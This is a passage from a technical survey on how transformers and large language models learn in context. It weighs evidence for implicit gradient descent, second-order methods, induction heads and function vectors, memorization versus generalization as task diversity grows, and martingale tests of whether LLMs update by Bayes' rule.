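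Dai, Sun and colleagues offer further evidence based on momentum, which often improves gradient descent by averaging recent gradients. They added an average of recent values to attention, and in models with 350 million parameters this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9% to 54.7%. But the change also gives recent tokens more influence, which helped language models in earlier work they cite, so that could be a simpler explanation for the improvement.

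Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found problems with both the measures and the baselines. Dai, Sun and colleagues had scaled each attention output to length one before subtracting the output without examples, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Let $z$ be the original output, and let $r$ and $r'$ be two random changes, perpendicular to $z$ and to each other, with squared lengths of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Both changed outputs then have length $2\lVert z\rVert$. After scaling and subtraction, the differences point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$, and their cosine similarity is

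$$\frac{(r-z)^\top(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{4\lVert z\rVert^2} = \frac14 ,$$

although the changes have nothing in common. Without the scaling, the average similarity between prompting and fine-tuning fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

The comparison of attention scores had a different flaw, because it used the scores themselves rather than the changes in them. Scores that hardly change look similar whatever the direction of the change. Deutch and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of the changes.

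They also ran the comparison on a network with random weights. Such a network cannot learn in context, so any similarity it shows must have another cause. Across the five tasks, the changes in attention output had an average similarity of about 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained network. For changes in attention scores, the average was 0.22 in the trained network and 0.15 in the untrained one, but the untrained network scored slightly higher on two tasks. The changes in attention output therefore provide no evidence of learned gradient descent, and the changes in attention scores provide only weak evidence.

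The order in which layers run is another reason to expect a difference. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for one layer depends on all the later layers, because they determine how that layer affects the loss. During a forward pass, those later layers have not run yet. Deutch and colleagues tried a variant of gradient descent in which each layer predicts the next token directly from its own output and is updated using only that prediction's error. The similarity to prompting rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention scores. These values are still low, and the researchers caution that the improvement might come from the variant's larger gradients.

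Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the 2023 language model LLaMA-7B on four classification tasks. They compared its predictions when given one to eight examples in a prompt with its predictions after fine-tuning on the same examples for 200 passes. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested an implicit inner model might be. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the ten most probable next tokens two predictions shared and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

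Prompting differed clearly from every version of fine-tuning on all three measures. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed the model's predictions less than replacing the prompt with fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues describe the 69% result as comparable to prompting with a few examples. They suggest that the prompt may help the model recognise a task it has already learned.

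This rules out only the fine-tuning procedures that Shen and colleagues tried. A model is likely to overfit after 200 passes over at most eight examples, so a shorter procedure might have matched prompting more closely. They also could not search every possible part of the model for an inner model, and they conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

Shen and colleagues also argue that a gradient step on the average loss is the same whatever the order of the examples, whereas a language model's output changes when they are reordered. Deutch and colleagues reply that gradient descent does depend on order if it uses one example at a time, as in the experiments by Dai, Sun and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested this case too, with eight news examples in ten orders, and prompting was still more sensitive to order than two common gradient-based training methods. Sensitivity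 to order is an equally good argument against exact Bayesian inference from independent examples, which also gives the same answer in any order.

Another argument, based on the sparsity of the weights, is less convincing. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero in a model the size of LLaMA, and Shen and colleagues found far fewer near-zero entries in LLaMA itself. But rotating the coordinates of the residual stream would fill the constructed matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the network computes. The rank of the matrices would be a better test.

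The negative results also do not affect the regression findings. Dai, Sun and colleagues studied the gradient of the transformer's own loss, while von Oswald and colleagues studied the gradient of a small linear model fitted to the prompt. Deutch and colleagues warn that using "gradient descent" for both has caused confusion.

### Looking for the steps inside the network

If a network takes gradient steps, the effect of an example should depend on the network's current estimate. Suppose a network estimates a single weight by taking a gradient step of size 1/6 on one example at a time. If its estimate is 1/3 when it reaches the example (2, 3), the example should add $2(3 - 2/3)/6 \approx 0.78$ to the estimate. If a researcher overwrites the estimate with 1, the same example should add only $2(3-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. A network that only sums inputs times outputs, scaled by 1/6, would add 1 in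 both cases.

Without such an intervention, one can still test whether a network's estimates improve from layer to layer at the same rate as an algorithm's improve from step to step. Fu and colleagues did this for noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, using a 12-layer transformer with softmax attention. They froze the network and trained a new output layer at each depth to get predictions from every layer. For each layer, they then searched for the number of steps of gradient descent, or of Newton's method, that gave errors most similar to that layer's.

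The average similarity hardly distinguishes the two algorithms, at 0.991 for Newton's method and 0.957 for gradient descent. But from the third layer to about the ninth, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations, while the matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially. A network that took one plain gradient step per layer could not improve this fast.

Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent. They gave the inputs 100 times as much variance in half the directions as in the other half, and chose new directions for every prompt. The network's predictions still matched those of 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as for equal variances, whereas gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. Preconditioning with a matrix stored during training cannot explain this, because no fixed matrix suits all the prompts.

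They also prove that a transformer with $k+8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations, though the proof replaces the softmax with another function and lets every position attend to every other. This construction completes only one iteration per layer, and the trained network was faster, so it was not simply following the construction. Fu and colleagues conclude only that the network approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. They do not claim that it uses Newton's method, since BFGS, another algorithm that estimates curvature, matched the layers in the same way. In a footnote, they add that later work found a variant of gradient descent that reaches similar convergence rates by approximating the matrix inverse implicitly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against plain gradient descent, but not against every variant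 of it.

In a version with one attention head per layer, 32 numbers per position were enough for the network to match least squares in 20 dimensions. That is too few to hold a 20-by-20 inverse matrix at one position, so the network probably does not use the ridge regression algorithm that Akyürek and colleagues constructed, at least not in its original form. By contrast, an LSTM trained on the same task made errors closest to those of gradient descent on one example at a time, with a similarity of 0.954, and fitted recent examples better than early ones.

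The new output layers are a kind of probe, so they show what can be extracted at each depth but not whether later layers rely on it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined probes with interventions to study language models that had not been trained for the task. They gave sequences from 75 HMMs, each with four hidden states, to 12 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts contained only the observations, so a model had to learn the statistics of the process from the prompt.

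As the context grew, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the process. No single algorithm matched them in every setting and at every length. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out Baum–Welch, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the parameters of an HMM, because it did well much earlier in the sequence than the language models did. The following candidates remained:

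- **Linear n-gram predictors** multiply a list $z_t$ of the last $n$ observations by a matrix $W_t$ fitted to the sequence so far.
- **Nonlinear n-gram predictors** do the same with combinations of observations, such as "A followed by B".
- **Spectral methods** use the frequencies of single observations, pairs and triples to update an estimate of the hidden state.

Dai, Gao and colleagues prove that transformers can carry out all of these. To find out which one a real model uses, they examined Qwen-3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers. At each layer, they reduced the residual stream to its few directions of greatest variation and trained a linear probe to read off a candidate algorithm's state. They then took pairs of sequences for which the algorithm's state differed, and used the run on the first sequence to alter activations in the run on the second. They copied over the whole activation,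 copied only the main directions, or made the smallest change that would switch the probe's output to the first sequence's state.

In the process where the latest observation almost identified the hidden state, changing the model's representation of simple pair frequencies steered its predictions nearly as well as changing its representation of the ideal observer's belief. In the process where the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, a good predictor had to combine many observations. The pair frequencies were still easy to decode there, but changing them had almost no effect on the predictions. Of the candidates, the linear n-gram predictor with $n=4$ had the most consistent causal effect across the two processes.

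In the noisy setting, the ideal belief was also decodable from the earliest layers, but even replacing the whole activation there did not steer the output. This may be because later layers can retrieve the earlier observations again from other positions. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly on the task, the ideal belief was decodable but the interventions failed altogether.

Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn approximations that resemble gradient descent and use a limited window of observations. The evidence is better for the limited window than for gradient descent. Their linear n-gram class includes predictors that fit the matrix $W_t$ by gradient descent and others that fit it by ridge regression. Their interventions also changed the n-gram predictor's output, $W_tz_t$, and not the fitted matrix. They decoded the matrix from the activations with some success, but this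 does not show how the model arrived at it. A one-layer transformer that they trained on a single HMM reproduced the best linear predictor's weights almost exactly, but it could store those weights during training and did not have to learn them from the prompt.

### Induction heads and function vectors

Research on the attention heads of language models has produced two other explanations, neither of which begins with an optimization algorithm. One is the induction head, which finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what followed it. The other is the function vector, an internal activation that summarizes the task in a prompt. Todd and colleagues introduced it in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Inserting this vector while the model processes another prompt can make it perform the task without examples. For instance, a vector taken from a list of words and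 their opposites should make the model continue "tall" with "short".

In small attention-only models, disabling induction heads removed much of the in-context learning, but disabling most other heads seemed to increase it. Olsson and colleagues attribute the apparent increase to their measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. A head that helps with ordinary prediction makes many tokens easy to predict without context, so disabling it leaves more for context to contribute. They also found that the effects of disabling several heads do not simply add up, so the effect of disabling one head can underestimate or overestimate its role.

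In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with heads that produce function vectors in larger models. They disabled each kind in turn and concluded that the function vector heads matter most for in-context learning. These heads were slightly deeper in the network. Few heads belonged to both groups, but heads in one group also tended to score fairly high on the measure that defines the other. This overlap complicates the older correlational evidence, because a head that looks like an induction head may matter for its contribution to a function vector. The definition of in-context learning may also matter, since copying lowers the loss on repetitive text even when the prompt contains no task.

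Both mechanisms are compatible with gradient descent. A "fuzzy" induction head gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the query and copies their outputs. With linear attention, this is the same computation as one gradient step from zero weights. A second step would go beyond copying because it needs the errors left after the first. The mechanisms can also work together, as they apparently did in the two-layer regression network of von Oswald and colleagues.

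Their construction is harder to reconcile with function vectors. Its attention layer never represents the regression weights explicitly and has to attend to the examples again for every query, so it contains no summary that one could copy into a prompt without examples. Other forms of gradient descent do produce one. The network that Zhang and Cao built for classification updates an explicit weight vector at every layer, and that vector would work as a function vector. A regression solution computed by another method would also work, as would a label that retrieves a task learned in training. The rewriting by Dherin and colleagues is compatible with all of these, since it includes a change of bias that they compare to function vectors.

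A function vector shows where a model stores the result of processing the examples, but not how the model computed it. For opposites or translation, retrieval is the simpler explanation, because the model had already learned the words in training. Gradient descent would be more plausible for a task that could not have appeared in training, if the vector changed after each new example in proportion to the error the previous vector would have produced on that example.

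## Which prior the predictions of small trained models fit

A network trained on a limited number of tasks can resemble either the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only those tasks, or the generalizing predictor, whose prior is the distribution the tasks were drawn from. For simple tasks, researchers can calculate what both would predict and check which one the network matches. The match depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training, and researchers disagree about whether to call the network's behavior Bayesian.

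### A threshold in the number of training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression in eight dimensions, with up to 16 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.25. Before training, they drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, with new inputs and noise. Their main network had eight layers and was trained on 128 million sequences. They compared its predictions with those of the memorizing predictor and of ridge regression, which is the generalizing predictor here.

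With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. The memorizing predictor also approaches ridge regression as $M$ grows, because its stored tasks cover the space more densely, but the network came close with far fewer tasks. With about 32,000 training tasks, the network was nearly optimal on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor was still much worse.

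This change was gradual, but a second experiment revealed a threshold. Raventós and colleagues kept $M$ fixed and increased the number of sequences per task, which would be expected to favour memorization. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, but closer to it when there were $2^{15}$ or more. They infer that with unlimited data per task, the change from one predictor to the other would be abrupt.

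The threshold depends on the model and its training as well as the data. For a four-layer network it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making this small network deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalizes large network weights during training, lowered it. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to the dimension of the problem, to about $2^{16}$ tasks in 32 dimensions. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found a similar transition in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) finds that linear attention's performance on new tasks improves with diversity at a very different rate from the memorizing predictor's.

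### The case for calling it non-Bayesian

Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected training loss, yet these networks converged to a solution with a higher loss, so Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot explain their predictions. Ridge regression is Bayesian under a Gaussian prior, but it is unclear why a network's predictions would fit that prior when a different one gives a lower training loss.

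A network might simply remember its training tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each point in the memorizing prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this blurred predictor.

They also considered whether the networks needed more training. Below the threshold, a small network's predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away, and the training step at which they turned grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$. With more than $2^{10}$ tasks, the predictions did not turn away within two million steps, although this power law predicted that they would. However, the learning rate was falling during these runs, so the results do not show what unlimited training would do.

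When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, networks above the threshold matched the best predictor for that distribution rather than ridge regression.

### A weighted mixture of the two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that one should ask under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They apply rational analysis to training as well as to the prompt, and test the result on three families of tasks:

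| Family | A task | Memorizing predictor | Generalizing predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several types of ball | Infers which stored urn the balls came from | Counts each type and adds one to every count |
| Linear regression | A weight vector | Averages the stored vectors by how well they fit | Ridge regression |
| Classification | A random vector with one of two labels | Compares the query with stored vectors | Compares the query with vectors in the prompt |

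In classification, the query is a noisy copy of an item in the prompt. The memorizing predictor uses labels learned in training instead of the prompt's examples.

To locate a network $h$ between the two predictors, Wurgaft and colleagues use the relative distance

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,q_{\text{gen}})-d(h,q_{\text{mem}})}{d(q_{\text{gen}},q_{\text{mem}})}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how much two sets of predictions differ. It is 0 for a network identical to the generalizing predictor and 1 for one identical to the memorizing predictor. In all three families, more training tasks moved networks towards 0. At intermediate diversity, networks first came close to the generalizing predictor and later moved to the memorizing one, a change known as transient generalization.

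They model the network's prediction as a mixture,

$$q = w\,q_{\text{mem}} + (1-w)\,q_{\text{gen}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

where $\eta$ is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the memorizing predictor after training. By Bayes' rule, $\eta$ is the difference between the two predictors' log-likelihoods plus the difference between their log priors.

If a predictor's average loss per training sequence is $L$, its log-likelihood on $N_{\text{eff}}$ sequences is $-N_{\text{eff}}L$. For the prior, Wurgaft and colleagues use $2^{-K^\beta}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the predictor. The log prior is then $-K^\beta\ln 2$, and subtracting the generalizing predictor's total from the memorizing predictor's gives

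$$\eta = N_{\text{eff}}\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

An ideal Bayesian learner would count every training sequence in full. Neural networks learn less from each step as training continues, and Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss still to be removed after $n$ steps is proportional to $1/n^\alpha$. The sum of these amounts over $N$ steps grows as $N^{1-\alpha}$, so they set $N_{\text{eff}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$:

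$$\eta(N,M) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}}) - \ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

The first term increasingly favours memorization as training continues, because the memorizing predictor has lower loss on the training tasks. The second term usually favours generalization, because the memorizing predictor needs a longer program to store $M$ tasks.

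The three fitted parameters are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A larger $\alpha$ makes later training count for less, $\gamma$ converts training steps into evidence, and $\beta$ determines how heavily program length counts against a predictor. One step of the derivation is not rigorous. It defines $\gamma$ by dividing by a predictor's loss but then treats $\gamma$ as a constant, even though the loss differs between predictors and changes with $M$.

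### The fit and the new predictions

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the parameters in 72 settings with different context lengths, dimensions and network widths. Each setting had 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. The mixture's predictions closely matched the networks', with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, mean agreement of 0.92 in classification and mean rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. In each family, the correlation between the calculated weight $w$ and the relative distance was at least 0.98. An earlier method that fits a separate weight for every combination of $N$ and $M$ would need more than 900 parameters in many of these settings.

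Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which generalization gives way to memorization:

$$N^*(M) = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,(L_{\text{gen}}-L_{\text{mem}})}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

More tasks make the numerator larger, because there is more to store, and the denominator smaller, because the two predictors become more alike. The exponent is also greater than one, so if $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time. The formula predicts that $N^*$ grows faster than linearly with $M$, and the urn experiments confirmed this. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but on 512 urns for ten million. If the two predictors become nearly identical, $N^*$ can grow without limit. An apparent threshold in task diversity might then only mean that the experiment ended before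 memorization appeared.

This is why they reject the conclusion that training above the threshold only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor. Suppose the two predictors are 10 units apart, and a network is 4 from the generalizing predictor and 8 from the memorizing one. Its relative distance is 0.30. If further training reduces these distances to 3.8 and 6.6, the network is closer to both, but its relative distance has risen to 0.36. Wurgaft and colleagues saw this pattern in regression with 256 and 512 tasks. The pattern is consistent with the distances to ridge regression that Raventós and colleagues measured, but not with their extrapolation. The runs with 256 and 512 tasks lasted 100,000 steps and had not reached memorization, so any claim about the longer-term outcome is also an extrapolation.

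The theory also predicted that networks would switch predictors along an S-shaped curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$, and that the change would be fastest near $\eta=0$. The observed curves appeared to have the predicted shape, but fitting each one took three extra parameters, and Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the speed of change from the fitted curves, so these tests are less demanding. They also found that $\beta$ falls exponentially as the feedforward blocks become wider, which fits the earlier finding that extra capacity makes small networks memorize more.

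### How demanding the tests are

The task distributions fix the two predictors in advance, and a network could fail to match either, so the objection that a flexible prior can fit anything has less force here. Networks do fail to match either early in training, a period that Wurgaft and colleagues exclude using a heuristic cutoff. After the cutoff, a freely chosen weight would still fit any network lying between the two predictors. The formula for $\eta$ makes the claim testable because three numbers have to account for hundreds of weights.

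Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's parameters on 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $M$ and tested it on the other 20%. Success on the held-out combinations shows that the formula does more than summarize the data it was fitted to. But the held-out combinations come from the same grid, so many are probably close to ones used in the fit, and the test mostly measures interpolation.

In the very long urn runs, a harder test of the formula, the two longest transitions took longer than predicted. Some networks trained with a constant learning rate also levelled off before reaching the memorizing predictor, contrary to the formula. Gradually lowering the learning rate sometimes helped. In regression, it worked after 500 warm-up steps but failed after 5,000.

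The complexity estimate is probably the weakest part of the argument. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated the length of the shortest program by compressing the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored tasks, with four compression programs and taking the smallest result. This assumes that what is short in Python is easy for a transformer. They left out the code of the PyTorch library, so solving a system of linear equations counts as a single command, although a transformer may need several layers to do it. Random task vectors also hardly compress, so the estimate for the memorizing predictor depends largely on how many digits the program happens to store.

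The estimate failed in three classification settings. When there were few tasks, the two predictors had similar losses and code lengths, so the formula did not strongly favor either, but the networks clearly memorized. Wurgaft and colleagues got a good fit by multiplying the generalizing predictor's code length by five in those settings only. Critics of flexible Bayesian models object to corrections chosen after seeing the results, although this one affected only three of the 72 settings.

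The mixture itself may also be less than fully Bayesian. Counting $N$ sequences as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ discounts evidence, which an ideal Bayesian would not do. The weight $w$ depends only on training, whereas a full Bayesian mixture would also update it on the prompt. Suppose the memorizing predictor allows only two coin biases, 0.8 and 0.2, the generalizing predictor has a uniform prior over biases, and each starts with a weight of one half. After 60 heads and 40 tails, Bayes' rule would favour the generalizing predictor by more than 8,000 to 1, so the predicted probability of heads on the next toss would be 0.60. With fixed weights, it would be 0.70.

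Prompts from unfamiliar tasks would show this difference most clearly, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks. They list this as a limitation. They also acknowledge that two predictors are not always enough, since earlier work on Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before, identified four. They do not explain how a network computes or combines the predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines the circuits involved. It also scores memorization separately for each training task, whereas the mixture has one weight for all tasks.

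### Other explanations of the same transition

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the transition in regression without a prior over predictors. They study kernel regression, which combines a fixed set of features and tends to learn simple patterns first. When they write the memorizing predictor as a sum of polynomials in the prompt's numbers, the terms up to degree three give approximately

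$$\hat y \approx \frac{d}{\ell+d+1}\sum_i y_i\,x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

for $\ell$ examples in $d$ dimensions, if the training tasks average to zero and each input coordinate has variance $1/d$. This is one gradient step from zero, with the same factor that Ahn and colleagues derived for linear attention, and in long prompts it is close to ridge regression. The higher-degree terms depend on finer details of the training tasks and pull predictions towards them. On this account, a model that generalizes is one that has not finished learning to memorize.

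Turnbull and Simon tested the idea on transformers by keeping the number of tasks at 256 and changing the tasks' fourth cumulant, a statistic that is zero for a Gaussian distribution. Reducing it to 30% of its usual value delayed memorization, and removing it kept the network close to ridge regression throughout training. They conclude that generalization depends on how Gaussian the set of tasks is, not on how many tasks it contains. The compression-based penalty does not obviously predict this result, because 256 vectors take about the same space to store whether their fourth cumulant is reduced or removed.

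For urns, Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when each predictor should appear without fitting any parameters. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows there are $M$ urns with $b$ types of ball but has to infer their contents from $n$ training sequences of length $T$. With enough data, its average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is about

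$$\frac{M(b-1)}{2nT}$$

nats per ball, which is half the number of unknown proportions divided by the number of balls in the training data. Memorization therefore requires more balls than there are proportions to learn. The generalizing rule needs an amount of data that does not depend on $M$, so with many urns it appears first. One-layer transformers followed both predictions.

In this theory, the amount of data over which generalization lasts grows in proportion to $M$, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that the training time grows faster than that. These results are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen varied the size of a fixed dataset and tuned the training for each size. A network may need more training steps than the data require.

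The ideal learner also weakens the case for the label "non-Bayesian". Before training, its predictions match the generalizing predictor's exactly, because it has no information about the particular urns. As it gets training data, its predictions move towards the memorizing predictor's, even without a penalty on program length. The memorizing predictor is optimal only if the training tasks are known in advance, and a network has to learn them.

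However, a shortage of data cannot explain why the regression networks above the threshold stayed close to ridge regression. With $2^{15}$ tasks in eight dimensions, there are 262,144 task weights to learn, and the main network trained on about two billion examples, nearly 8,000 for each weight. An ideal learner would presumably have identified the tasks from that much data, so the cause must be in the network's architecture or training. Calling the network Bayesian therefore explains little unless one also specifies how these constrained it.

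### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

All these comparisons use the network's predictions, and different priors can lead to the same predictions. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which a Gaussian prior and a prior under which some weights are expected to be zero both give an average prediction of 0 for the same query, but the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other.

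Their method of recovering beliefs from generated continuations, described earlier for coins, is called predictive Monte Carlo. It needs a network that outputs a full distribution, and for regression it has two steps:

1. Starting from a prompt, or from nothing, draw a random input, sample an output from the network's distribution, add both to the sequence, and repeat many times.
2. Fit least squares to the completed sequence, which gives one estimate of the weight vector.

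Repeating the procedure gives a collection of weight vectors. If the order of the examples does not affect the probability the network gives to a sequence, and the sequences are long enough, these vectors are samples from the network's implicit posterior, or from its implicit prior if the prompt was empty. This follows from de Finetti's theorem, which shows that any infinite sequence whose probability does not depend on the order of its examples behaves as if someone first drew a hidden task and then generated independent examples from it.

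When a network was trained on eight regression tasks, its samples from an empty prompt clustered near the eight training vectors instead of spreading out like a Gaussian. Aswadi and colleagues also reproduced the main findings about task diversity in regression, urns and Markov chains. As the number of tasks grew, the recovered posterior moved from the memorizing posterior to the generalizing one. At intermediate diversity, it approached the generalizing posterior during training and then moved away. For urns with prompts of 16 balls, the shift with task diversity was visible in the recovered posterior but not in a direct comparison of predictions.

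Aswadi and colleagues did not check how closely their networks met the condition about order. Where the samples match a known prior or posterior, the match is good evidence that the method worked. A large language model usually has no known posterior to compare with, and Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the method would work on one.

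## Whether large language models update by Bayes' rule

Nobody knows the prior of a large language model trained on web text. If such a model sees five heads and five tails and then gives heads a probability of 0.7, it may be violating Bayes' rule or applying it correctly to a prior that strongly favours heads.

Order is another difficulty. Bayesian inference from independent examples gives the same answer in any order, but text does not consist of independent examples. A reader who sees heads, tails, heads, tails, heads, tails might reasonably suspect an alternating pattern, but would not after seeing three heads followed by three tails. A model that reacts to order may therefore be following Bayes' rule with a wider set of hypotheses than the experimenter considered. The theory of Xie and colleagues, which treats text as the output of hidden Markov models, allows order to matter.

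It is also unclear what counts as a language model's belief. One candidate is the probability it gives to the next token, and another is the number it writes when someone asks how likely something is. Most of the studies below use token probabilities or samples drawn from them.

### A test that works for any prior

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a consequence of Bayes' rule that does not depend on the prior. They assume exchangeable data, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias $\theta$, and $D$ is the record of the first $n$ tosses, with heads as 1. A Bayesian's forecast for any later toss is the posterior mean of $\theta$, so

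$$P(Z_{n+1}=1\mid D) = \mathbb{E}[\theta\mid D] = P(Z_{n+k}=1\mid D).$$

The left side of the equation is the forecast for the next toss. To estimate the right side, one has the language model generate the tosses in between, adds each to the prompt, and averages the forecasts over many continuations. The model's own samples contain no new information about the coin, so the average forecast should not change. A quantity whose expected future value equals its present value is a martingale, and Falck and colleagues call this requirement the martingale property.

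The Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior passes the test because the probability-weighted average of its possible next predictions equals its current prediction. After heads, heads, tails, it gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and another tail would lower it to 3/6, so the weighted average is $0.6 \times 4/6 + 0.4 \times 3/6 = 0.6$.

A predictor that exaggerates the majority might forecast heads with probability $(h+1)^2/[(h+1)^2+(t+1)^2]$ after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. After the same three tosses, its forecast is 9/13, or 0.692. This rises to 0.8 after a head and falls to 0.5 after a tail, which average to 0.708 when weighted by the predictor's own probabilities for heads and tails. The expected next forecast is therefore higher than the current one, which no prior over the coin's bias can produce. Shuffling the observed tosses would not reveal this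 fault, because the predictor uses only the counts.

Passing the test does not prove that a predictor is Bayesian. The gradient learner described earlier moves its probability $p$ a quarter of the way towards each outcome. Its expected change is

$$\tfrac14\big[p(1-p) + (1-p)(0-p)\big] = 0,$$

so it passes perfectly, even though its predictions depend on the order of the tosses. Full exchangeability is a stricter condition, and by de Finetti's theorem it does imply Bayesian inference about some hidden quantity.

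### Drift in older language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4, all released by 2023. The prompts stated that the data were independent and came from one distribution. One statistic compared the first half of each generated continuation with the second half, and another measured correlations between generated samples. They then checked whether the results fell within the range that a reference Bayesian predictor produced under the same procedure.

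The first experiment used coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25, most results were within the Bayesian range, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When they generated 100, more results fell outside the range. In a further test, Llama and Mistral generated ten times as many tosses as they had seen and drifted steadily towards heads.

The second experiment used numbers from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. With a true mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5's samples had a variance of 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows the noise has a variance of 1 must predict a variance of at least 1. In the third experiment, the prompt listed whether each patient had a fever and whether they had a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian range.

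Falck and colleagues also measured how much the estimated bias of a fair coin varied between continuations. This spread should shrink as the prompt grows, but it shrank more slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian predictor. They conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian.

The long coin runs are the weakest part of the evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of straying from the task at each toss, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues raise this possibility, so they kept continuations fairly short and removed outliers. The Gaussian failures are harder to dismiss because they occurred in short continuations. But the test rules out only predictors that treat the data as exchangeable, so a Bayesian who doubted the prompt's statement that the data were independent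 could also fail it.

### Averaging over the order of the examples

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They ask instead how many bits the violations cost. Let $b$ be the exact Bayesian prediction, $q_g$ the model's prediction when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. Then

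$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J,$$

where $J \ge 0$ is the cost of using a single order instead of the average. For example, suppose that the correct probability is 0.6 and a model gives 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for the other. Its average is exactly right, and its individual predictions are always wrong. The cost is about 0.03 bits per prediction.

For prompts of 256 coin tosses, Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.020 bits more for the next toss than the Bayesian predictor, and the 14-billion-parameter version needed 0.011. These figures look tiny, but after 256 tosses there is very little left to learn. By the $1/(2\ell)$ rule given earlier, not knowing the bias costs an ideal predictor only about 0.003 bits at that point. Adding 0.020 gives the loss that the ideal predictor would have after about 32 tosses. (Part of the excess may come from the scoring, since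 Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform guess into each prediction, which can add up to 0.0145 bits.)

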